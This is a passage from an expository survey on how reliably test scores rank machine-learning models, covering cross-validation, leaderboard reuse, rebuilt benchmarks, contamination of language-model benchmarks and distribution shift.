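It is also easy to misread which error cross-validation estimates. A hospital that cross-validates an algorithm and then trains a final model on all its data wants to know that model's error. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for ordinary linear regression, under standard assumptions, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on many datasets of the same kind better than it estimates the final model's error. Once the recorded features are fixed, the estimate is statistically independent of the final model's true error, so the hospital would learn just as much about its model from cross-validation on another hospital's outcomes for patients with the same features.

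Bates and colleagues also find that the usual margins of error can be much too narrow. In a simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 features, intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and they needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. The standard calculation treats the errors on different cases as independent, but they are correlated because every case is used for both training and testing. Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation, which measures the real variation by repeating cross-validation on many subsets of the data.

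A confidence interval for the difference between two models' errors can be less reliable than one for a single model's error, even though noise shared by the two models cancels in the difference. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (Bayle, Janson and Mackey, 2025) shows this for two versions of the Lasso with slightly different settings. The Lasso is a form of linear regression that sets some of the features' weights to exactly zero. Cross-validation gave accurate intervals for the error of one version, but its intervals for the difference between the two were far too narrow, and more data did not help.

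The cancellation causes the problem. Changing one training case changes a model slightly. For a single model, this effect is tiny compared with the noise, so the calculation can ignore it. Between two nearly identical models, the noise cancels and the true difference is also tiny, so the effect becomes relatively large. However, ridge regression, a close relative of the Lasso, gave valid intervals for both the error and the gap, as did a simplified version of the Lasso when every feature really mattered.

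Bayle and colleagues offer a safe alternative, which is to calculate a slightly wider interval for each model separately and then take the largest and smallest gaps that the two intervals allow. For models A and B, this would give a margin of 5.8 points instead of 1.9, because it ignores the overlap in their errors. A and B don't need this method, because they are finished models scored on a separate test set, with no retraining.

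*The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* describes a more general limit on what anyone can learn about algorithms, as opposed to finished models. Suppose an analyst can run an algorithm but assumes nothing about how it works or about the data, and has barely more cases than the algorithm needs for training. If the analyst accepts a 5% risk of wrongly passing an algorithm that does no better than guessing, a perfect algorithm has at most about a 10% chance of passing. The same kind of limit applies to comparing two algorithms, because a pair of algorithms is mathematically equivalent to one algorithm with two outputs. Comparison is therefore not always easier, but it is when the methods learn steadily and differ enough, as Wager assumes.

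### Using the same test many times

A public test set may score thousands of models. If all of them were fixed before anyone saw a score, this does surprisingly little harm. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often chance can put one score far from the truth, and adding up the probabilities for *k* models gives

$$P(\text{some score is off by more than } \epsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\epsilon^2 n}$$

On 1,000 cases, this inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that a single score is within 4.3 points of the truth. The margin is wider than the earlier 2.5 points because the inequality uses no approximation and holds at any accuracy. With the same confidence, all the scores of 1,000 models are within 7.3 points, and those of a million models are within 9.4.

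The guarantee fails when people use earlier scores to design later models. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that needs no machine learning. On a test with yes-or-no answers, a contestant submits many lists of random guesses, then takes a majority vote of the lists that score above 50%. Each of these lists was slightly lucky on the test cases, and the vote accumulates that luck. With 1,000 lists and 1,000 cases, the combined list would score about 71% on the test, although it would be right only half the time on new cases. This kind of error distorts the ranking as well as the scores. The combined list would rank above an honestly built model that scored 70%, because the two don't share the same luck and it doesn't cancel when their scores are compared.

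On an ordinary leaderboard, the error from this attack grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). Contest organisers often respond by limiting how many entries a team may submit each day. Blum and Hardt instead propose a leaderboard called the Ladder, which releases less information:

1. A team submits a model, and the Ladder calculates its score privately.
2. If the score beats the team's previous best by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
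3. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

The random-guess attack works only if the team can tell which lists were slightly lucky, and the Ladder mostly hides this. With a margin of one point, the Ladder also shows a team at most about 100 improvements, however many models the team submits. The number of possible feedback sequences is then small enough for Hoeffding's inequality to cover every model that the team might design in response.

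Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the Ladder's best published score is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup>. Going from 1,000 submissions to 100,000 raises this bound by less than a fifth, but raises √(*k*/*n*) tenfold. The Ladder achieves this by giving up accurate scores for weaker submissions. Its protection also weakens if one contestant opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

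A practical version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically, using the paired standard error. If a team had submitted model B and then model A, the margin would have been 0.94 points, and the Ladder would have published A's three-point improvement.

Blum and Hardt reran the photo-quality contest with this version, using 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The rankings barely changed because the contestants had not overfitted much. On separate data, only two of the next nine submissions differed significantly from the top one after a correction for multiple comparisons, so even a well-protected ranking may not reliably distinguish the top entries. Blum and Hardt also suggest that reuse is sometimes harmless without any protection because researchers who check only whether a new model clearly beats their previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

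### What has to be shared

The errors in two models' scores cancel only if the models are tested on the same cases and the errors are largely the same. Unequal tuning makes the errors differ. In a simulation in *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error* (Guan, 2018), the labels were coin flips, so every model's true error was 50%, yet the lowest cross-validation error among the settings tried averaged 44.5%. A method tried with many settings gains more from this selection than one tried with few. Guan therefore warns that a method with five adjustable settings and a validation error of 6% may be worse on new data than one with a single adjustable setting and an error of 10%.

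Distribution shift can break the second condition too. If, per thousand cases, the target population has 50 more that models A and B both get wrong and 50 fewer that both get right, A's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and B's from 77% to 72%, so the gap stays at three points. If it instead has 50 fewer cases that only A gets right and 50 more that only B gets right, A's accuracy still falls to 75%, but B's rises to 82%, which puts B seven points ahead.

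Both shifts replace one case in twenty, and A's accuracy falls by the same amount in each. A shift can change the gap between two models by up to twice as much as it changes either score, because one score can fall while the other rises by the same amount. Theory can't guarantee either the scores or the ranking without an assumption about how a shift affects different models, or some data from the target population.

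## Test sets rebuilt by the original recipe

Researchers can measure how a particular shift affects scores and rankings by collecting new test data. Rebuilding an old test set produces the mildest shift they can arrange. They return to the same source, follow the original instructions and run existing models on the new cases. No developer has tuned a model to those cases, and the population is nearly the same, so an old score should predict the new one if it can predict performance on any new data.

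In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks by following the original procedures. CIFAR-10's creators had taken its pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails filed under search keywords, and had paid students to pick out clear examples. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 picture back to its keyword and collected new pictures under the 250 most common keywords in the same proportions, so "stealth bomber" remained the most common keyword for airplanes. One researcher did the students' job and chose about 9,000 candidates. Another did the original researchers' job and removed the unclear ones. After removing near-duplicates of old pictures, they had a test set of about 2,000.

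For ImageNet, the researchers downloaded 208,145 candidate photographs from Flickr, the source of almost all the old test images, mostly from the year after ImageNet's 2012 release. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at grids of 48 photographs and selected those that showed a named object. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who selected it is its *selection frequency*. The grids also included old ImageNet images, to measure their selection frequencies too. For each of the 1,000 categories, the researchers then picked ten new photographs whose selection frequencies were distributed like those of the old images, for a total of 10,000.

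Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed:

| Benchmark | Model | Old test | New test | Fall | Rank, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-15 | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 27 → 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 → 31 |
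| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |

On each benchmark, the models' new scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against their old ones. In percentages, the lines are

$$\text{CIFAR-10: new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7, \qquad \text{ImageNet: new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

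For ResNet-152, the ImageNet line gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, and the measured accuracy on the new test set was 67.0%. The old score of 78.3% had a sampling error of about 0.4 points, but as a prediction of the new score it was more than 11 points too high.

However, nobody could have used the line to forecast ResNet-152's accuracy in advance, because fitting it required labels for the new images, and anyone who has those labels can test ResNet-152 on them directly. Recht and colleagues also ran cross-validation on the original CIFAR-10 images, but it did not reveal the drop. VGG-15 scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on all five splits, nine points above its accuracy on the new test.

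### Three possible causes

Recht and colleagues split the fall into three gaps. In terms of accuracy,

$$\text{old score} - \text{new score} = \underbrace{(\text{old score} - \text{acc}_{\text{old}})}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - \text{acc}_{\text{new}})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(\text{acc}_{\text{new}} - \text{new score})}_{\text{sampling gap}}$$

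where acc<sub>old</sub> and acc<sub>new</sub> are the model's true accuracies on the populations behind the two test sets. The sampling gap is the luck of the draw in the new test. With 10,000 images it is at most about one point, so it can't explain a fall of 11.

The adaptivity gap is the amount by which years of tuning against the old test inflated its scores. If this were the main cause of the drop in scores, later models should have lost more than earlier ones, because their designers had learned more from the old test. A one-point gain on the old test would then have meant a gain of less than one point on the new one, giving the fitted line a slope below 1. Both slopes were above 1, so Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution gap was mainly responsible, meaning that the new images were slightly harder for the models. They could not exclude a form of overfitting that affects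 every model equally, since this would lower the line without changing its slope.

A slope above 1 might suggest that better models also cope better with change, but it has a duller possible explanation. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which each image has a difficulty *τ*, each classifier has a skill *s*, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(*s* − *τ*), where Φ is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the normal distribution. If difficulties are normally distributed with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², a classifier's accuracy is

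$$\text{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

Making the images harder on average raises *μ*, which moves every classifier down the curve by the same distance. The order stays the same, but a strong classifier loses fewer points than a weak one because the curve is nearly flat close to 100% and steeper lower down. A single shift of 0.45 turns 98.4% into 95.5%, 93.0% into 84.7% and 85.6% into 73.0%, all within 0.2 points of the measured CIFAR-10 accuracies in the table. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration, not as the true explanation. If it is roughly right, the CIFAR-10 slope is steep more because accuracies are crowded near 100% than because the best classifiers are especially robust. The case against overfitting still holds, because later classifiers lost no more than a uniform rise in difficulty would predict.

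The researchers also tested several other explanations on CIFAR-10:

- About 8% of the old test images were near-copies of training images, which would have raised a typical model's score by only 0.6 points.
- Retuning a network for the new images gained half a point.
- Adding half of the new images to the training data gained about as little.
- A network trained to tell old test images from new ones was right at most 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing.
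- Nine graduate students who labelled the hardest images from both sets did no worse on the new ones, on average.

### How much depends on cleaning the data

The researchers showed how sensitive ImageNet scores were to the choice of images. They assembled two more test sets from the same pool of candidates, using photographs that more workers had selected. All three sets had correct labels.

| How the researchers chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
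|---|---|---|
| To match the old test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected each image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-selected images in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The same models therefore either fell far short of their published accuracy or slightly exceeded it, depending on the rule about annotator agreement used to build the test set. Accuracy differed by 14 points between the sets, about as much as it differed across nearly all the neural networks in the study. On each set, though, the new scores followed a straight line when plotted against the old ones.

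The headline result came from the set in the first row, which was supposed to be as easy to recognise as the old images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that it was not, because the selection frequencies were noisy. They explain the problem with two piles of coins. Coins in pile A always land heads, and coins in pile B are fair. Someone who wants coins from pile B that match pile A flips each one ten times and keeps those that land heads every time. About one fair coin in a thousand passes. The coins that pass have the same record as those in pile A, but they will land heads only about half the time on the next ten flips.

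The Flickr candidates resembled pile B because they included many unclear photographs, whereas the old ImageNet images had already passed a quality check. Only about ten workers judged each photograph, so some of the many mediocre candidates got high selection frequencies by luck. An old ImageNet image with the same selection frequency was more likely to deserve it. Recht and colleagues had checked that average selection frequencies in the two sets were similar, at 71% for the old images and 73% for the new, but this check reused the same judgments, so it could not reveal the effect of luck.

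Engstrom and colleagues use a simplified version of the process to calculate how much bias remains after matching. With *n* workers per image, a share *n*/(*n* + *c*) of the matched set is distributed as intended, and the rest is distributed like the unfiltered pool. The value of *c* depends on the mix of images in the pool. Adding workers reduces the bias, but no finite number removes it entirely. In the case they plot, *c* is 4, so the unfiltered share is 29% with ten workers and 9% with 40.

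They then showed both sets of images to 40 new workers each. The old images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new images were harder to recognise. (Both figures are higher than in the first study, probably because Engstrom and colleagues screened their workers.) The original data showed the same effect, as the fall in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14 when the researchers repeated the matching with five workers' judgements per image instead of ten.

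To correct for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated how accurate the models would have been if the new images had matched the old ones. Reweighting the images by the new readings cut the average fall from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because even 40 judgements are noisy, they also fitted a statistical model of the true selection frequencies behind the readings, which left 3.6 ± 1.5 points unexplained. Overfitting, a real difference between the photographs, or further annotation effects could account for this remainder. For example, the old images had by then been approved by two generations of workers and the new images by only one, and the two generations may have had slightly different standards.

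The correction also weakens the argument from the slope, which falls from 1.13 to 1.01 (plus or minus 0.09). Gains on the old test still carry over in full to the new one, which remains evidence against growing overfitting, but there is no longer good evidence that the gains are larger on the new test.

About two-thirds of the drop in accuracy therefore came from the way the replicators cleaned their data. For a user whose photographs resemble the new set, 67% is still the right estimate of ResNet-152's accuracy. But even a careful team with the original instructions could not keep the difficulty of the test constant, so a fall in scores on a rebuilt test is not a direct measure of overfitting.

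### Digits and reading questions

MNIST allowed a cleaner experiment. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were later lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed them from the original scans, refining their image processing until its output matched the known digits almost pixel for pixel. They didn't need annotators to select new images, so the noise that affected the ImageNet experiment could not arise.

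Error rates were only slightly higher on the lost digits. The error rate of LeNet-5, an early neural network for reading digits, rose from 0.82% to 1.08%, and the best model's rose from 0.24% to 0.32%. Some of this may be overfitting to the 10,000 public digits. But error also rose, from 2.95% to 3.19%, for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training digits and has little to tune. That suggests the lost digits were slightly harder. The models ranked in almost the same order on both sets, and the same model came first on both.

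Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable ranking to paired comparison. In their example, two classifiers have error rates of 2.0% and 1.7% on the same 10,000 digits. The worse classifier alone misclassifies 40 digits, and the better one alone misclassifies 10. The conclusion that one is better holds at 95% confidence even if this is one of 4,545 such comparisons. By contrast, after only 50 experiments the margin of error on the 2.0% grows to half a percentage point, which is too wide to separate the two classifiers.

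On a new test set for SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, models kept nearly the same scores as well as nearly the same ranking. A SQuAD model reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and picks out the words that answer a question about it. Its F1 score, from 0 to 100, measures how much the words it picks overlap with the correct answer. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues collected questions on new Wikipedia articles and ran more than 100 existing models on them. The new scores differed from the old ones by 1.5 points on average, and the old scores accounted for 99% of the variation in the new ones.

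It is unclear why scores held steady on the new SQuAD test set but fell on the new ImageNet one. Miller and colleagues had the original software and the original list of 10,000 articles. Their workers also wrote questions about randomly chosen paragraphs, whereas the ImageNet workers had to filter a large pool of photographs that might not match their labels. This probably made the difficulty of the SQuAD test less likely to change.

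On test sets built by the same procedure from other kinds of text, average scores fell by 3.8 points for New York Times articles, 14.0 for Reddit posts and 17.4 for Amazon reviews. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set, and their scores fell by only 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points. Changing the source of the text lowered these models' scores far more than four years of competition on one test did.

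### Language models that may have seen the test

Developers of language models can also spoil a test by training their models on large amounts of internet text, which may include the test questions and their answers. *Contamination* is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall an answer instead of working it out, so its score overstates how well it will do on new questions.

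The best-known early check was a remake of GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how Scale AI paid people to write new problems without help from any language model. Each writer saw three old problems and wrote new ones that took a set number of steps to solve. Other people then solved the new problems independently, and the team discarded any whose answers disagreed. The new test, GSM1k, contains 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts.

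Zhang and colleagues checked in several ways whether the new problems were harder than the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would have given 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8k did about equally well on both tests. The new test was therefore no harder, and perhaps slightly easier.

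Some models nonetheless scored up to 8 points lower on the new test. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, lost little or nothing. A model could therefore lose a lead of several points if its score on the old test was inflated and its rival's was not. The models with inflated scores had still done more than memorise answers, since Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

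Contamination explained only part of the fall in scores. Models that assigned higher probability to the old test's wording, a sign that they might have been trained on it, tended to lose more, but the relationship was loose. One of the models with the most inflated scores showed little sign of having been trained on the questions. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems, or chosen the version that did best on the test. The Llemma models were trained on a few of the test problems, yet their scores were hardly inflated.

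GSM1k is now out of date, since leading models were already scoring above 95% on the original test, GSM8k, by mid-2024. Researchers have moved to harder problems, and some keep replacing them. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems are released, before developers can train on them. Many models scored 10% to 20% higher on the 2024 edition of the AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, than on the 2025 edition. The researchers take this as a strong sign that the 2024 problems had leaked into training data.

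Eight of the 2025 problems already existed online in similar form, so a recently published problem is not necessarily new. The contest also has only 30 problems, each worth more than three percentage points, which limits how precisely it can measure a model's performance or separate models of similar ability.

Rebuilding can also be automated. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) makes private tests from each new six-month batch of scientific preprints in eight fields. Software cuts the articles into fragments and turns them into questions, for instance by deleting words for the model to fill in. Because the procedure never changes, annotators' standards can't drift as they may have on ImageNet, although the articles can still change over time.

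Rewording old questions takes less work than writing new ones. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports that replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 7.7 points on average, while changing only the sentence structure lowered it by 1.6. The models' ranking mostly held on MMLU but changed noticeably more on SQuAD and on AMEGA, a medical test. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also found that rewording changed accuracy but largely preserved the ranking. Neither result proves contamination, because a model may be sensitive to phrasing even on questions that were not in its training data.

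### When contamination changes the order

Contamination, like any other error in a score, changes a ranking only if it affects some models' scores more than others. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) calls contamination *uniform* if it raises every model's score equally and *differential* if it raises some more than others.

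Xiao and Cheng looked for contamination by comparing each model's accuracy on original questions with its accuracy on reworded versions. Rewording can make a question harder for any model. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible ending to a passage, even clean models lost about 21 points. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted a clean model's loss from the loss of each model they suspected of contamination. They tested this method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Those models had an average excess loss of 18.7 points, while models trained only on legitimate material had none.

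The original and reworded questions ranked 47 publicly released models in almost the same order across four benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. When Xiao and Cheng added deliberately contaminated models to the GSM8k ranking, one fell 17 places on the reworded questions and another fell 10. In a simulation, contamination had to favour half the models by about 16 points on half the questions before the order changed much. The measured excess was 3.5 points or less for 95% of the public results.

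The finding is reassuring about those models, but it covers less than the title suggests. The median excess among the public models was zero, so their order may have held because few were measurably contaminated, not because all were contaminated equally. They also ranged from small to very large, and a few points of inflation can't reorder models whose scores are far apart. The ranking is less reliable for a buyer choosing between the top two. The largest excess, 16.4 points for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8k, would be enough to reverse the order of almost any two leading models. All 47 models also date from 2023 and 2024. The method failed to detect models trained on reworded test questions, though a comparison with newly written questions did detect them.

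More recent evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. *BenchChecker* (2026) recalculates the scores of the benchmark's top ten entries after removing tasks it identifies as contaminated. On bugs that would take a person one to four hours to fix, every entry lost more than 20% of its score, equivalent to falling from 50% to below 40%. On easier bugs, the losses were under 10%. The remaining tasks may differ in difficulty from the removed ones, so contamination may not account for the whole loss. If contamination accounts for most of it, the old scores overstate performance most on the long tasks, which would save programmers the most time.

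An entry on such a leaderboard combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and turns its output into actions. On a related benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench, entries with the same model but different scaffolds lost nearly the same share of their scores, differing by at most 3.3 percentage points. The inflation therefore largely cancels when a developer compares scaffolds for one model, so the developer can still learn something from the contaminated tasks. It may not cancel between models from different companies, which have trained on different data.

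## Whether scores and rankings carry over to different data and tasks

Rebuilt test sets are meant to differ as little as possible from the originals. Data from a hospital or a wildlife agency may differ far more, because they come from other scanners, cameras or places. Researchers have therefore also tested models on deliberately different data to see whether scores and rankings carry over.

### Accuracy on the line

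In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They tested each model on new cases from its training population and on cases from a shifted population. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, the models usually fell close to a straight line, as in the rebuilt image tests.

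The line is straightest after a transformation. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so equal improvements in skill bring smaller gains as models approach it. Miller and colleagues corrected for this with the inverse of Φ, the S-shaped normal curve that Recht and colleagues used in their model of image difficulty. The inverse turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. On this scale,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}) + b$$

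with the same *a* and *b* for every model. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Original data | What changed | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same categories, pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Software added fog to the pictures | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
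| Computer-drawn objects | Lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's settings, training it longer, or giving it more data from the same population generally moved it along the line.

Accuracy can fall a lot even when models' scores on the two tests lie close to a line. If *a* is 0.7 and *b* is zero, a model that scores 84.1% on the original test will score 75.8% on the shifted one, and a model that scores 97.7% will score 91.9%. Someone who knew the line could predict those scores well. But *a* and *b* differ from one shift to the next, and measuring them directly requires labelled cases from the new population. Some methods try to estimate them without labels.

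The ranking of models with similar scores is also less certain than these R² values suggest. The models range from very crude to very good, so two models that score a point apart can swap places while both stay near the line.

Older theory does not explain why so many different models should share a line. It limits how far accuracy can move when the data change, but allows any pattern within that limit. Miller and colleagues propose a simple mathematical model in which a line does appear. Each case has *d* numerical features and belongs to one of two equally common classes. The features average *μ* in one class and −*μ* in the other, with random noise of size *σ* around those averages. A classifier multiplies the features by its weights *θ*, adds up the results and chooses a class by the sign of the total. Its accuracy is

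$$\text{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

Suppose the shift multiplies *μ* by *α* and the noise by *γ*, and also moves *μ* a distance *β* in a random direction Δ. Putting the new values into the formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

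The first term puts every classifier on a line with slope *α*/*γ*. The second term moves a classifier off the line if its weights point towards or away from the shift. When there are many features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any weights chosen without knowing that direction, so the second term shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*. With 100,000 features, the last fraction is typically about 0.003.

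The explanation requires the classifiers' weights to be unrelated to the shift and the noise to keep its shape. Miller and colleagues tested the second condition on CIFAR-10. R² was 0.44 when they added random noise of equal strength in every direction to the test pictures, and 0.93 when the added noise varied in the same way as the pictures.

The most serious exception was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, in which models look for breast-cancer cells. Models that were 95% accurate on tissue from the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, the accuracy of guessing, to 95% on tissue from a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The new hospital could therefore learn almost nothing from the original score about whether a model would be useful there.

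### When better models do worse

On Camelyon17, models that score higher at the original hospitals can score lower at the new one. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) started with ten networks trained by the dataset's creators and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all ten, the versions that did slightly better on the original hospitals did worse on the new one. They then trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features, which produced a wider range of accuracies. As accuracy at the original hospitals increased across these classifiers, accuracy at the new one first rose and then fell.

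Earlier researchers could easily have missed this pattern. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the versions with ten passes, with all ten networks on one graph, the downward trends disappeared, leaving a vertical line of models with similar original scores and very different scores at the new hospital. Comparing many network designs does not necessarily help reveal the pattern, because different designs often learn to use the same features.

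A shortcut can produce such a reversal. Suppose that most cows in the original photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, and the reverse is true in the target population. Of two models, the one that relies more on the background will do better on the original test and worse on the target population. In the formula above, its weights point against the shift, so the second term is no longer negligible.

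Shortcuts alone may not be enough to reverse the order of models. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images after creating an artificial link between an image's region and its label. With correct labels, networks that did better on the original data also did better on the shifted data. When they corrupted many of the labels and trained the networks until they had memorised every label, the correlation between accuracy on the original and shifted data became negative. It stayed positive, though weaker, for networks that had not fully memorised the corrupted labels. In a simpler simulation with noisy labels, more training data raised accuracy on the original population and lowered it on the shifted one.

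Accuracy on original and new data can also be positively correlated overall but negatively correlated on a large part of the new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to detect whether an image showed any abnormality, and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between accuracy on the original four collections and on the fifth was 0.86. The researchers then ran an automated search for images on which models with higher original accuracy did worse. They found a set of 55,000, 77% of the fifth collection, on which the correlation was −0.60.

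Most of the images can show one trend while the whole collection shows the opposite. For example, if a better model lost two points of accuracy on 77% of the images and gained 20 points on the other 23%, its overall accuracy would still rise by about three points.

Salaudeen and colleagues ran the search with some models and checked the result on others, so the set does not merely reflect quirks of the models used in the search. Random sets of images kept the strong positive correlation, while the most often misclassified images showed almost none. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs, so a clinic that treats many such patients could choose the wrong model by following the overall ranking. The sets varied greatly in size. In a collection of photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest set with a clearly negative correlation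 held only about 6% of the test images.

These reversals mostly involve features that predict the answer in one population and mislead in another. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) adds an intermediate case. It finds that the relation between a model's accuracies on two groups bends into a moon shape when such features are present, but not when they are absent.

It is harder to say how often an ordinary buyer would see a reversal. Sanyal and colleagues added the shortcut and the wrong labels themselves, and Salaudeen and colleagues searched for the worst set of images. But Teney and colleagues used standard training methods and found reversals of varying strength on four of five further datasets. A positive correlation is common enough to make the better-scoring model a sensible first choice, but a buyer who suspects a shortcut should test that model on local cases.

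### Ranking training methods and ranking finished models

The experiments described so far kept the models fixed and changed the test. They rank finished models, which is what a buyer needs. Someone who plans to train a model on new data needs a ranking of training methods instead, and the two kinds of ranking can behave differently when the data changes.

A ranking of finished models may change on new data even when the categories stay the same. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 networks of the same design, each trained by a different method to learn visual features from ImageNet pictures without using their labels. The rank correlation with the original test was 0.92 on the rebuilt ImageNet test and 0.62 on sketches of the same kinds of object. DINO came first on the original test with 75.1%, and MoCo third with 74.4%. On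 sketches, MoCo came first with 26.1%, and DINO fell to eighth with 19.2%.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested whether a ranking of training methods would survive a much bigger change. They built a dataset with ImageNet's scale, 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each, but made it differ in almost every other respect:

- **Categories:** They excluded ImageNet's categories and chose others that had little to do with one another, whereas ImageNet has many closely related ones, such as breeds of dog.
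- **Source:** The pictures came from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned images from across the web, and not from searches that people had checked.
- **Labels:** Software assigned each picture to a category by comparing its caption with a dictionary definition. Nobody corrected the mistakes.

A network trained to tell ImageNet pictures from ImageNot pictures was right 97% of the time. In an earlier, similar check, a classifier trained to tell the original CIFAR-10 test images from the rebuilt ones did barely better than guessing.

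Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine network designs from scratch on ImageNot. The designs ranged from AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, to the much newer Vision Transformer and ConvNeXt. Because they already knew how the designs ranked on ImageNet, they might unconsciously have kept adjusting the training until each design ranked where they expected. To prevent this, they fixed the number of training attempts in advance and widened the range of settings only if a design failed to train.

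All nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, but their accuracies were much lower, about 40% to 60% instead of 57% to 85%. The best design's lead over AlexNet shrank from 28 percentage points to about 20, but its accuracy was about 1.5 times AlexNet's on both datasets. Across all nine designs, the ratio of each design's accuracy to AlexNet's had a correlation of 0.99 between the two datasets.

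This is strong evidence that progress on ImageNet did not depend on its particular categories or careful labels. It is weaker evidence about small differences, because nine designs spread over 28 points are more likely to stay in order than nine with similar scores. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the designs on the much smaller CIFAR-10, the margins of error overlapped for most of the best designs.

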